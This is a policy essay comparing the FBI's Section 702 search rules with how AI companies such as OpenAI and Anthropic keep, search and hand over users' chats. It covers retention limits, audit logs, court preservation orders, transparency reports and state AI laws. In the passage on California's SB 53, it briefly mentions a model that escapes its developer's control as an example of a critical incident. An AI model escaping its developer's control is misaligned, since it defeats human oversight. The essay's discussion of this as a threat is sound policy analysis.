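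The retention periods for flagged chats have a problem similar to the FBI's rule on reviewed messages. If a classifier mistakes a Dungeons & Dragons player's combat statistics for a threat, his chat could be kept for two years, while another user's is deleted after 30 days. A company could avoid this by returning a chat to the ordinary schedule once a reviewer has cleared it.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

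The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. They wanted to use ChatGPT's records to show how often it reproduced their articles. They also feared that people who had used it to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete their chats.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Under the order, conversations that users deleted disappeared from their screens, but OpenAI kept copies in a separate store. The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

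OpenAI called the demand a "sweeping and unnecessary" overreach and appealed. It limited access to the preserved conversations to a small legal and security team. One ChatGPT user tried to join the case, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance, but the judge refused. She distinguished an order to preserve conversations from an order to disclose them.

That distinction was correct, but preserving the conversations made it possible to disclose them later. It also left users relying on OpenAI to argue for their privacy, when OpenAI had its own reasons to resist handing over evidence.

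OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025. In an update that October, OpenAI wrote that it was still storing some conversations from April to September, excluding those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The period probably starts in April because OpenAI kept deleted chats for 30 days, so it still had some that users had deleted in April when the order arrived.

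The publishers then won access to a different set of conversations. They had asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to run its own search of the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision in January 2026.

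OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million directly relevant. But the publishers needed the other chats too, to calculate what share contained copied articles. The judges agreed that even chats without copied articles could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense.

Removing names gives only limited protection, so the court also relied on a protective order that restricted who could see the logs and how they could use them. The order is a serious safeguard because a lawyer who broke it could be punished, but it is again a rule about the reader's conduct.

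The two orders affected different people. The preservation order overrode OpenAI's promise to delete, although the company's policy had always contained an exception for legal duties. The 20 million logs came from earlier chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. If the company had deleted every chat after 30 days, it would have had no sample from 2022 to offer.

A court can stop future deletions, but it can't bring back what a company has already destroyed. A company isn't allowed to start deleting evidence once it expects a lawsuit, so it should choose a short retention limit before a dispute arises. OpenAI's customers with zero-retention contracts were the safest because the company had no stored text of theirs to preserve.

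### What a short limit would miss

With a 30-day limit, Picone's analysts could have searched only the last month of calls when they learned something new. An AI company's investigators would have the same difficulty. If someone asks a chatbot for one harmless-looking part of a weapon recipe every six weeks, a 30-day archive never holds more than one of the requests.

A strict 30-day rule would also have deleted the chats from the Tumbler Ridge suspect's banned account before OpenAI loosened its criteria for telling the police, so OpenAI could not have rechecked them. But this is a reason to keep conversations that a reviewer has found dangerous, not everybody's. OpenAI could have kept that account's chats for two years and still deleted other people's harmless chats after 30 days.

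A user who builds a weapon slowly, over many chats, is the harder case because no single message would trigger a flag. A company could keep a running risk score for each account and delete the text. The score would use information from old chats without letting an employee read them, but a reviewer could no longer check whether a high score came from chemistry homework. The score would also be a lasting judgment about the user, who couldn't easily challenge it.

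Early deletion can hurt innocent people too. If a company deleted a chatbot's replies after 30 days, a defendant in the Brazilian farmer's position might lose any evidence that he had been writing fiction. Once FBI staff recognize that a message could help a defendant, they must keep it as if it were evidence of a crime. An AI company that refers someone to the police should likewise preserve the entire conversation, including the parts that make the user look harmless.

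Neither the NSA nor the FBI appears to have published evidence that five years is the right period. They could test this by recording the age of each message that contributes to an intelligence report. If nearly all useful messages were under two years old, keeping messages for another three years would greatly increase the number of stored conversations but add very little intelligence. If old messages often identified terrorists, the agencies would have a much better case for keeping them.

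AI companies could run the same test on confirmed cases of misuse. They would need to include cases they discovered through outside tips. Otherwise, a company with a 30-day archive would find only misuse that shows up within 30 days and conclude that its limit was long enough.

### Keeping the log after the chats are gone

Deleting records of searches can make it impossible to investigate the people who ran them. The Justice Department already had this problem with the FBI's old participants filter. If a deletion deadline meant to protect people from agents' searches also covered the agents' query logs, auditors could lose the records they need to review those searches.

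An AI company therefore needs to keep its search log longer than the conversations. The log is also far smaller. If staff run 1,000 searches a day, it would accumulate about 1.8 million entries in five years, compared with 1.83 billion conversations in the earlier example.

If a company keeps its log after deleting the chats, an auditor may see that a reviewer opened four conversations because of a suspected threat, but can't judge that reason without reading them. The Justice Department had up to 180 days to audit an FBI search. A company with a 30-day limit would have deleted the text before an audit that late.

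The company could require its auditors to finish within 30 days. If that is too fast, it could give them a separate archive containing only copies of the conversations that employees opened. The FBI's procedures allow something similar. Its audit systems may hold raw data for up to one year, but no one may use them for intelligence analysis. An AI company could probably limit its audit archive to 180 days, provided the auditors met their own deadline.

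Under this exception, the company would keep a user's deleted chat for several months because an employee had looked at it. Despite this drawback, the exception is worthwhile, since otherwise an employee who had snooped on an ex-wife could wait for the evidence to be deleted. The company should tell users about the exception, because "deleted within 30 days" would no longer be true for everyone.

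Keeping the log longer also prolongs the risk it poses to privacy. After five years, it might still show that a safety team suspected a man of planning to attack his former boss, although he had only been venting. When his chats expire, the company could replace his account number in the log with a code that only the auditors can trace back to him. The auditors could still investigate a complaint about the search, but the reviewers who read his messages could no longer look him up.

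## Courts, boards and public reports that check the searchers

The FBI is part of the Justice Department, so the FBI staff who search Section 702 data and the lawyers who audit them all work for the Attorney General. A court, a watchdog board and several congressional committees also check the program, but they get most of their information from the intelligence agencies. The agencies publish statistics about the program every year.

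### The court and its outside lawyers

Each year the FISC decides whether the agencies' procedures comply with the law and the Fourth Amendment, and considers how well the agencies have followed those procedures. Since 2024, RISAA has required the judges to appoint at least one amicus curiae (an outside lawyer who advises the court) for each review, unless they find this would be inappropriate or cause too much delay. Until then, the requirement applied only when a case raised a new or significant legal question.

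These lawyers have had some effect. When the government sought approval in 2025 to use Section 702 against drug trafficking, the amici warned that the drug data would probably make the NSA's checks on foreign travelers expose a significant amount of information about Americans. According to the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the government then tightened its rules. With limited exceptions, the NSA may pass on information about an American from these checks only if it is significant foreign intelligence and necessary to protect against terrorism or the drug trade.

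An amicus can argue only about what the court knows. The FISC kept approving the program for a decade while FBI agents used the participants filter, and learned of the filter only after Justice Department reviewers noticed it in 2024.

### Justice Department reviewers

The department's lawyers report violations to the FISC. This check worked in the case of the filter, but ten years late. Before 2023, the lawyers reviewed samples of searches by visiting some of the FBI's field offices each year and generally looking at 90 days of searches at each. They prioritized larger offices, so some smaller ones waited four years for a visit. A 90-day review would have covered about 6% of that time.

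The filter left no entries to review, so the fuller audits the department now runs could not have revealed it. The reviewers noticed it while visiting an office, which is a good reason to continue such visits.

They did not stop the FBI's second filter, which the department had apparently approved before the FISC objected in March 2026. Lawyers who have approved a tool are in a poor position to notice that it breaks the rules. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, made a broader complaint in CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026). He said the audits depend on the FBI to log its searches properly: "You're trusting DOJ and the executive to engage in self-policing."

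Software could check searches almost as they happen. RISAA required a study of this, and in May 2025 ODNI concluded that the FBI lacked the resources to introduce such software within a year.

### A watchdog board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is supposed to have five members from both parties, confirmed by the Senate for six-year terms. It can read classified material and publish its findings. Its 2023 report described the gaps in the Justice Department's audits, including the four-year waits. Most members also recommended that a court approve searches for Americans, but two dissented.

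In January 2025 two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, received emails asking them to resign. The administration then fired them without giving a reason, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025), a summary of their lawsuit. The only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican and one of the two dissenters in 2023. With one member, the board lacks the quorum it needs to vote.

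In May 2025, federal judge Reggie Walton ruled that the firings were illegal. He wrote that allowing them would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). In July, the D.C. Circuit appeals court (2025) rejected the argument that the public needed the two members back for the board to work. It pointed out that the Supreme Court had paused orders restoring members of other agencies despite similar arguments.

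The appeals court then paused the case until the Supreme Court decided whether the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The dispute was apparently still open in November 2026, when James urged the court to side with the board (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

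The April 2026 report on Section 702 is only a staff report because the board no longer had a quorum to vote on it. The board had approved the project in December 2024, when it still had one. The staff questioned the agencies, explained the misleading drop in the 2021 search figures, and gave Congress a longer classified version. But unlike the board's 2023 report, a staff report can't show where the board's members disagreed.

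The staff also seem to have missed an important ruling in their public report. Their account of the participants filter ends with the Justice Department approving a new version of it, and doesn't mention that the FISC had objected to the agencies' filter tools 16 days before the report came out. The classified version of the report may cover the ruling.

The board also matters to people outside the United States. LeBlanc told Just Security that the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, an agreement that lets companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, relied substantially on the board's independent reporting. That data can include a German's conversations with an American chatbot.

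### The silence about speech recognition

After Snowden's leaks in 2013, President Obama appointed a review group on surveillance, and the oversight board published detailed reports. The Intercept found no mention of speech recognition in either body's reports. The secret intelligence budget did mention it, but The Intercept saw no clear sign that anyone in Congress had noticed.

Public information was enough for the reviewers to ask about keyword search of recordings. The Pentagon's research agency had funded speech recognition since the early 1970s. In 2011, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies announced a program to "provide effective search capability for analysts" who work with huge amounts of recorded speech.

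They may have asked and kept the answer classified, but the way they divided their work probably contributed. The board's main reports each covered one legal authority, such as Section 702, while the NSA could use the same speech tool on calls from several sources. Executive Order 12333, the legal authority behind most known examples, got much less public attention.

Litt, the intelligence director's lawyer, complained in 2015 that The Intercept had made "absolutely no distinction between technical capabilities and legal authorities". The official reviews explained the legal authorities at length but left out a technical capability that changed what those authorities allowed. Anyone who audits an AI company should therefore start by listing every tool that can read the archive, whatever policy the tool falls under.

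### What Congress can see

RISAA allows 12 members of Congress to attend FISC proceedings: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the intelligence and judiciary committees. Each can also send up to two staff members.

The Justice Department's rules of November 2024 made this access much less useful. Observers may not take notes, they face limits on discussing the hearing with colleagues, and they must leave when the court discusses certain protected information. Members of Congress can attend without accepting the rules, but their staff cannot. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, objected in November 2025. CyberScoop reported that Grassley's concern had been resolved by April.

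Congress has had more effect by changing the law, as it did in 2018 and 2024. The bill that the House passed in April 2026, which later stalled, would have required the FBI to send its written reasons each month to a civil liberties officer at ODNI, who could refer suspicious searches to an inspector general, according to the text and debate on congress.wiki (2026). An agent who knowingly broke the rules on searching for Americans could have faced up to five years in prison.

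These reviewers would still have worked for the executive branch. The bill ordered an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, but only of how the agencies choose their foreign targets. The agencies report following those rules more than 99.8% of the time. Most of the trouble has come from the searches, and the bill gave the office no role in checking them.

### Rulings that the public reads too late

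The government took 13 months to release the FISC's April 2022 opinion on the FBI's improper searches. That was slow, but the release still came 11 months before Congress passed RISAA, so the public could discuss the abuses before the vote. The government released the court's March 2025 opinion after about six months. The March 17, 2026 opinion was still secret when the House voted on April 29, when the Senate voted in June, and when the law expired a week later.

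Members of Congress with access could read the opinion, but they could not quote it in debate or explain to voters how it had affected their decision. Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, complained that the administration was keeping it in a secure basement room at the House.

Baratta (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that ODNI is responsible for declassifying the opinion. An executive branch office that oversees the criticized agencies therefore decides when the public can read the criticism. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration is breaking the law by withholding the opinion. The government has a legitimate interest in protecting its sources and methods, but it could black out the sensitive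 passages, as it has done with earlier opinions.

Senator Ron Wyden has also warned colleagues, in a letter published by his office, that several administrations had relied on a secret legal interpretation of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that his warning concerns a separate classified opinion, not the March opinion as some reporters assumed. The public knows even less about this separate opinion than about the March one.

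### The yearly statistics

The intelligence agencies have published figures on their surveillance since 2014. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), they had 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, 20% more than the year before.

Published figures can show an unexpected change without explaining it. In 2025 the number of phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers in data from one kind of business-records order rose from 63,260 to 268,369. The increase came even though most of that power expired in March 2020 and the FBI can use what remains only for older investigations and offenses. Goitein told The American Prospect, "Something is very wrong there." ODNI did not answer the magazine's questions about the report. The explanation may be mundane, such as one order that covered a very large set of records, but without the published count, outsiders would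 not have known to ask about the increase.

Goitein also distrusts the rise in the FBI's crime-only searches and suspects that agents are misusing the exception for evidence the government must give defendants. According to ODNI's report, agents opened the results of only 245 of the 1,081 searches, so in most cases nobody read any messages. That makes widespread snooping less likely but doesn't show why agents ran the searches.

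The published statistics also left out searches made through the old filter, because those searches were missing from the log used to compile the totals.

### "From 278,000 to 127"

The oversight board's staff argue that all three branches of government scrutinize Section 702, and that to their knowledge no comparable program in American history has had more privacy protections. Defenders can also point out that the public learned of the FBI's 278,000 improper searches from a court opinion, and that the Justice Department's own lawyers reported the filter. But most of what the public knows about the NSA's speech search came from leaked documents.

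This is a strong argument. A program with no oversight might have had the same abuses and a spotless public record.

Representative Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, made a weaker version of this argument in the April debate. He said that improper searches had fallen "from 278,000 to 127". But the count of 127, like the 98.6% compliance rate, leaves out mislabeled searches and searches run through the old filter. Glenn Gerstell, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, also told CyberScoop that the reforms had had a dramatic effect, but he admitted that "we don't have the data" on whether any of the searches run through the filter broke the rules.

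Raskin replied that the reforms depended on watchdogs the administration had since removed: inspectors general, most of the oversight board, and compliance staff at the Justice Department. He also alleged that FBI agents had searched the bureau's databases for damaging information about a New York Times reporter who had written about Patel, the FBI's director. According to Raskin, the FBI denies searching the Section 702 data. The query log should show whether that is true, but the FBI and the Justice Department hold it.

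The defenders are right about how the past abuses became known, but disclosure took years and depended on officials whom a president can dismiss or reassign.

### What AI companies report

No court reviews an AI company's search rules each year, and no outside lawyer argues for its users. A company could appoint such a lawyer or an oversight board, but it could also dismiss them when they became inconvenient. Meta tried to avoid this problem by funding its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts, through an independent trust.

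AI companies' transparency reports mostly cover governments and rule-breakers. In 2025 OpenAI counted government demands for the content of chats separately from demands for other account data. Anthropic also published the number of accounts it had banned and of appeals. These figures help the public judge the police and the companies' enforcement, but they don't show how often employees open conversations. OpenAI's count of referrals to the police covers only the few cases that reach the end of its review process.

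Federal law lets companies report the number of national security demands they receive from the government only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499. A company that received none could therefore publish the same range as one that received 400.

### Data protection authorities

Privacy regulators have more power than the oversight board ever had. In the European Union, they can inspect a company's records, order it to stop using personal data and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide revenue. In March 2023, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. ChatGPT became available again in Italy about a month later, after OpenAI gave users more information and a way to keep their chats out of training.

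European users can also ask about searches directly. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case involving a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer could find out when and why the bank's staff had looked at his data. He could learn their names only if he needed them to enforce his rights. A ChatGPT user in Berlin could presumably make the same request of OpenAI, though someone in Ohio can't make it of the FBI. The answer will be useful only if the company has kept a good log of its searches.

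The United States has no general privacy regulator, but the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In *FTC Says Ring Employees Illegally Surveilled Customers* (2023), it accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. One employee allegedly viewed thousands of recordings of women, some from cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms, until a colleague noticed. Ring could not tell how many others had done the same because it had not monitored access. It agreed to pay $5.8 million.

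The Ring case shows that an American regulator can punish employees' searches of stored recordings. It also shows the main weakness of this kind of oversight, which is that regulators usually act after a complaint or a news story, and people whose chats an employee has read have no way of knowing they have reason to complain.

### State AI laws

Three states have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to report on their safety work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison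 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws are about catastrophes, although the reports and audits they require sound like what the FBI's critics want. In California, a critical safety incident is an event such as a death caused by stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) or by a model that escapes its developer's control. An employee reading his ex-wife's chats would not count, nor would a hacker copying the whole archive, although ordinary data breach laws might apply. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, mainly employees who work on catastrophic risks and report them. The New York and Illinois laws appear to have the same focus.

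They may indirectly encourage searching. A company that promises in its safety framework to look for users who are building weapons has to scan conversations to keep that promise. An Illinois auditor could criticize the company for scanning too little, but the law doesn't seem to require the auditor to check whether employees read too much.

Another California law, SB 243, comes a little closer. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This measures one thing that happens after software detects a worrying message, but not how many people read the message.

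A legislature could still build on these laws by adding employees' access to conversations to the list of things to audit. The states already know which companies are covered, and Illinois will require those companies to hire auditors.

### Comparable statistics

To be comparable with the intelligence agencies, an AI company would have to publish at least the following:

| What the government publishes about Section 702 | What an AI company would publish |
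|---|---|
| Number of foreign targets | Number of accounts that scans flagged or staff watched |
| Search terms about Americans | Searches of conversations by staff, contractors and AI tools, and the number of accounts searched |
| Searches about politicians, journalists and religious groups | Searches about journalists, regulators, competitors and people suing the company |
| Crime-only searches, and how many led agents to open the results | Searches for each purpose, and how many led somebody to open a conversation |
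| Hidden names of Americans that the NSA revealed to other agencies | Number of times staff traced an anonymized chat to an account |
| Searches audited, and violations by type | The same |
| FBI investigations of Americans that began with Section 702 data | Bans and referrals to the police, with known outcomes |

The company would also need to publish its counting rules and keep them the same from year to year. It should report automated scans and human searches separately. In a combined total, a scan of a billion chats would look tiny if it counted as one search, and would make the searches by employees impossible to pick out if each chat counted separately.

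It could also do better than the agencies by publishing how many conversations it stores and how many of them a person has read.

Some figures will need an explanation. The number of Americans' identities that the NSA revealed at other agencies' request nearly doubled in 2025, from 12,873 to 24,487. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure. An AI company's total could also jump after one large spam investigation, and a one-sentence explanation would prevent a lot of unnecessary alarm.

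## Where the comparison with AI companies holds and where it fails

Suppose the security manager of the Calder Building, an invented office tower in Denver, finds a printed page in a stairwell. It lists the exits, the guards' shifts and the gas lines, and it reads as if a chatbot wrote it. She sends a photo of it to an AI company, where an investigator wants to see every chat from the last 90 days about attacking the building.

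### The investigator's search

The FBI's rules for Section 702 data are the best comparison, because they are the strictest and the best documented.

| Step | FBI agent searching Section 702 data | Investigator at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Foreign intelligence, or a threat to life | Enforcing the company's usage policy |
| Facts | The page must make a useful result reasonably likely | No published standard |
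| Written reason | None, unless the agent is looking for a particular American | No published requirement |
| Approval | None for a single place name; a lawyer for a batch of terms | A team manager at Microsoft; elsewhere, only limits on which staff have access |
| Record | Search term, date and searcher, for at least five years | No published requirement |
| Audit | The Justice Department checks a sample | Outside firms check security controls, not reasons |

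The FBI requires surprisingly little for this search. "Calder Building" doesn't identify a particular American, so the agent would not normally need to write a reason or ask a lawyer, even if everyone in the results lived in Denver. The strict rules protect people an agent searches for by name, but here the agent is looking for people whose names nobody knows yet. An FBI lawyer might have to approve the search if the building housed a synagogue, and the deputy director might have to approve it if the building housed a newspaper.

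*S. 4738* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Wyden introduced in June, would close this gap. It covers any search with a significant purpose of finding information about people in the United States, whatever words the agent types. The agent could still run the search but would need a court order or an exception to read the results. One exception covers imminent threats to life, and the agent would have to explain its use to the FISC within seven days. If the court disagreed, the government generally could not use what it had learned.

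An AI company's investigator also has to decide how to search. At one million conversations a day, 90 days of chats total 90 million. Perhaps 4,000 of them mention the Calder Building, mostly because people want to know about parking or are applying for jobs there. An AI model could read those 4,000 and pick out 60 that seem to involve violence. Those 60 might include a thriller writer's notes, a tenant's angry complaints about her rent and the chat that produced the page.

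This search would miss a man who wrote only "my old office". To catch him, the model would have to read all 90 million chats for their meaning. If it wrongly flagged one in 100,000, the investigator would have 900 more chats from innocent people to look at.

Deleted chats, temporary chats and programmers' API traffic usually disappear after about 30 days by default, so if a plotter deleted everything as he went, the search would cover only about a third of the 90 days. An FBI agent would normally have at least five years of messages to search.

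### The police ask for the same chats

Suppose the security manager takes the page to the Denver police, who ask OpenAI for the same 60 chats. OpenAI's policy, in effect since January 1, requires a warrant for the text of conversations (OpenAI, 2026). It also requires the police to identify the accounts they want, which they can't do, just as the detectives in the Cleveland poisoning example couldn't.

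Pfefferkorn gives a similar example involving Google. A warrant for everyone who searched for a certain street address could identify an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and a pizza courier. She also asks whether OpenAI can find accounts from a prompt when the warrant doesn't name any, how far back it could search and how much work that would take. If OpenAI's own investigators ran such searches every week, the company would have difficulty telling a judge that they were impossible.

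Police do not seem to have obtained long lists of ChatGPT users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed the contents of chats in response to 62 government requests, covering 84 accounts. If no two requests covered the same account, no single request covered more than 23 accounts. These figures exclude national security demands, which OpenAI reports only as between 0 and 249.

The police could also make an emergency request, which doesn't need a judge. They would have to describe the danger, explain why there was no time to get a warrant and show how the data would help. OpenAI doesn't list identifying the account among the requirements for an emergency request, so the Calder Building search might be possible this way. The company decides case by case, and it disclosed data for only one of the ten emergency requests it received in those six months.

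A detective could more easily phone OpenAI's safety team and describe the page. The team could then run its own search and notify the police if it found an imminent and credible threat. A court might decide that the detective had turned the company's search into a government search, depending on what he said on the phone. That problem would not arise if the security manager made the call instead.

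The user would also probably be less likely to hear about it. OpenAI promises to tell users before it gives their data to a government that demands it, except in emergencies or under gag orders. The promise doesn't cover cases that the company refers to the police on its own initiative.

Those cases may now be the more common ones. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the contents of chats in the first half of 2026, while the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter alone. Total government demands have also grown about elevenfold, from the 71 Pfefferkorn found in the second half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026.

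### How an AI company differs from an intelligence agency

People on an intercepted call don't know that the NSA is listening, whereas a chatbot user types to the company's own product after accepting its terms. This difference is a fair reason to let the company scan chats for threats without asking a judge, but a much weaker reason to let an engineer read about the user's divorce. The people users write about haven't accepted any terms. If the angry tenant tells the chatbot about her neighbor's drinking, the neighbor is in the archive only because of somebody else's conversation, much like the cousin in Ohio. An employee who wants to search for the neighbor's name should need a written reason and approval, whatever the tenant agreed to.

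An AI company can close an account but can't arrest anyone. For most people, losing a chatbot is an annoyance, so a company can reasonably ban users with less procedure than the FBI needs to investigate them. But some bans are mistakes. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3%. That low rate could mean that the bans were nearly always right or that nobody reviewed the appeals very carefully.

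This difference mostly disappears when the company calls the police, who can arrest people. The FBI's level of care makes sense from that point on, and a second reviewer should have to agree before the company gives anyone's name to the police.

Companies also get blamed for failing to warn. Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, four Canadian ministers met OpenAI to discuss how to prevent another. Two days later, O'Leary promised them a direct contact for Canadian police and regular reviews of how sensitive the company's automated detection should be. If OpenAI's reviewers read a novelist's draft, ministers are unlikely to call a meeting about it. Anyone at the company who must approve a search therefore has far more to fear from refusing than from agreeing.

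FBI lawyers are under the same pressure, but they also have to worry about the Justice Department's auditors and the FISC. An AI company needs somebody outside the investigation team whose job is to object to unnecessary searches. A company can still set limits voluntarily. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

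The distinction between Americans and foreigners makes little sense for a company with customers everywhere, but borders still affect access to their chats. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary provides ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The Denver police would usually have to go through diplomatic channels to get those users' data, while an OpenAI investigator could presumably search chats from Denver and Dublin together.

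Referrals to foreign police are riskier. In some countries, the police might describe a plan to occupy a ministry as an attack on a building. OpenAI checks foreign governments' demands against human rights norms, but its community safety document bases referrals on the danger to others and doesn't mention what the police might do with the report. The company should consider this before every referral to a foreign force.

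The NSA's software had to turn noisy phone calls into text and often got the words wrong. An AI company's archive is mostly text already, and a model can read all of it. The agencies may be gaining a similar ability. *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), by Allie Maloney, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that a model could continuously scan the Section 702 database for "certain sentiments or attributes". The software the agencies use is classified, so this is a warning about what they could do.

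A model that reads everything calls for stricter rules, because neither bad audio nor a shortage of linguists limits how much it can search. It could also protect privacy by discarding obvious false hits before a person sees them. Wyden's bill defines a query as any technique for finding information, "whether manual or automated", and attributes each automated search to the employee who caused it. An AI company could usefully do the same, so that nobody could claim the model ran a search on its own.

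Finally, an AI company can make money from what it finds. The 4,000 chats about the Calder Building might reveal which tenants plan to move out, and a rival landlord would pay for that information. The company's own sales staff might want to know what the tenants think of its competitors' chatbots. The FBI's querying rules mostly test whether a search serves one purpose, foreign intelligence, so they offer little help to a company that searches chats for safety, repairs and research. The company would need an extra rule that only the safety team may see the results of a safety search.

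### Developers, lawyers and whistleblowers

The most suspicious chats about the Calder Building might come from a business, such as a security consultancy that has built an evacuation planner on the AI company's API. In its prompts, the consultancy lists the exits, the guards' shifts and the gas lines, and asks where an attacker would strike first. The investigator's search would return these chats near the top of the results, along with a confidential list of the building's weak points. A consultant may have accidentally dropped the page that was in the stairwell.

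A phone call to the consultancy could resolve this before anyone read its files. Anthropic already asks government agencies to request business customers' data directly from those customers where possible. An AI company could likewise require its own investigators to ask the customer first, unless the customer is the suspect.

A false alarm can also leave the consultancy's secrets with the AI company for up to two years, because Anthropic applies its two-year limit for flagged chats to its plans for organizations too. But a business can't assume that every consumer rule applies to it. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) explains that the July 8 changes covered only consumer accounts.

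Competitors might try to obtain those secrets through a lawsuit. According to OpenAI's *Civil user data requests* page, a request should specify the records, the period and, where applicable, the account. OpenAI may reject a request that is too broad, so a rival that asked for every chat mentioning an unreleased product would probably fail at first. But a judge can order OpenAI to hand over more. In the newspapers' copyright case, it had to hand over 20 million chats.

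Legal advice is harder to protect. A law firm defending a man accused of threatening the Calder Building would quote his threats in its drafts, so the search would find the drafts. An investigator who opened them would read the man's defense, and prosecutors might too if the company referred the chats to the police. Prosecutors who seize a lawyer's files often have a separate team remove the privileged material before they read the rest. An AI company could similarly send chats from law firms' accounts to a lawyer outside the investigation.

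Whistleblowers at the AI company itself face a worse problem, because the people they are complaining about may control the archive. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), OpenAI employees raised alarms internally that the company had failed to alert the police when users described violent plans. If one of them had asked ChatGPT to help write a letter to a regulator, OpenAI might have had a copy of the draft before the regulator received the letter.

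The FBI's rules for sensitive queries would not help an AI company much with searches about whistleblowers. The rules require the deputy director to approve searches about journalists and politicians. If a company copied them, a senior executive would decide whether to approve searches about whistleblowers, and that executive might be the subject of the complaint. An outside lawyer whom the executive can't dismiss would be a better choice.

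A rule that depends on names would also miss the most likely kind of search. A manager looking for a leaker can paste in a newspaper article and ask for similar chats, much as OpenAI's reported leak-hunting system starts with a published story. Like the Calder Building search, this uses no names. The extra approval should therefore apply to any search meant to find out who complained or talked to the press.

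The main appeal to Congress for AI safety rules mentions whistleblowers only briefly. In a September 16 letter, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" and asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. The letter lists whistleblower protections among other measures that deserve attention, not among its minimum requirements.

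### Government evaluators inside the companies

Three members of the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, and a discussion draft followed. One of them, California Democrat Sara Jacobs, said that "no industry gets to police itself". *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a law that would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and allow the government to stop dangerous models in an emergency.

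*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Two competing bills would leave the testing to independent organizations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval for each release of an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The White House has also given the leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

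These proposals are mainly about testing models, which evaluators can mostly do with prompts they write themselves. But they might well want real conversations, for example to check a company's account of an incident or to see how a model treats people who aren't testing it. The sponsors' announcement doesn't mention access to users' chats. An evaluator who opened the 60 chats about the Calder Building would be a government employee reading private messages, perhaps without a warrant, and might feel obliged to tell the FBI about the worst one.

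Congress could prevent this by giving evaluators the test results and the company's search log, but no identifiable chats unless a judge approved. The coalition complains in its letter that outsiders can't tell whether AI companies keep their own commitments on security and safety. The log would also let evaluators check at least the promises about who reads users' chats.

Using independent organizations would keep government employees out of the archive, but if a federal law made a private auditor read users' chats and report what it found, a court might still treat the auditor as part of the government. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are still asking for comments on the text, so they have time to add a rule. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

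### Internal rules, a judge or more reporting

George Croner, formerly the NSA's principal litigation lawyer, thinks the existing rules on Section 702 searches are enough. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *The clock is ticking on America's most important intelligence program* (2026), he compares calling the program "warrantless" to calling a microwave oven "unlicensed", which is true but irrelevant because nobody needs a license for one. He also points out that his opponents' bills let an analyst search for an American without a court order and require one only to read the results, although many of those opponents have said for years that the search itself violates the Fourth Amendment.

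He has a point about consistency, but the compromise is good, and an AI company could adopt it. The investigator could learn that 60 chats match before anyone decides whether she may open them. If 6,000 matched, her team lead could tell her to narrow the search.

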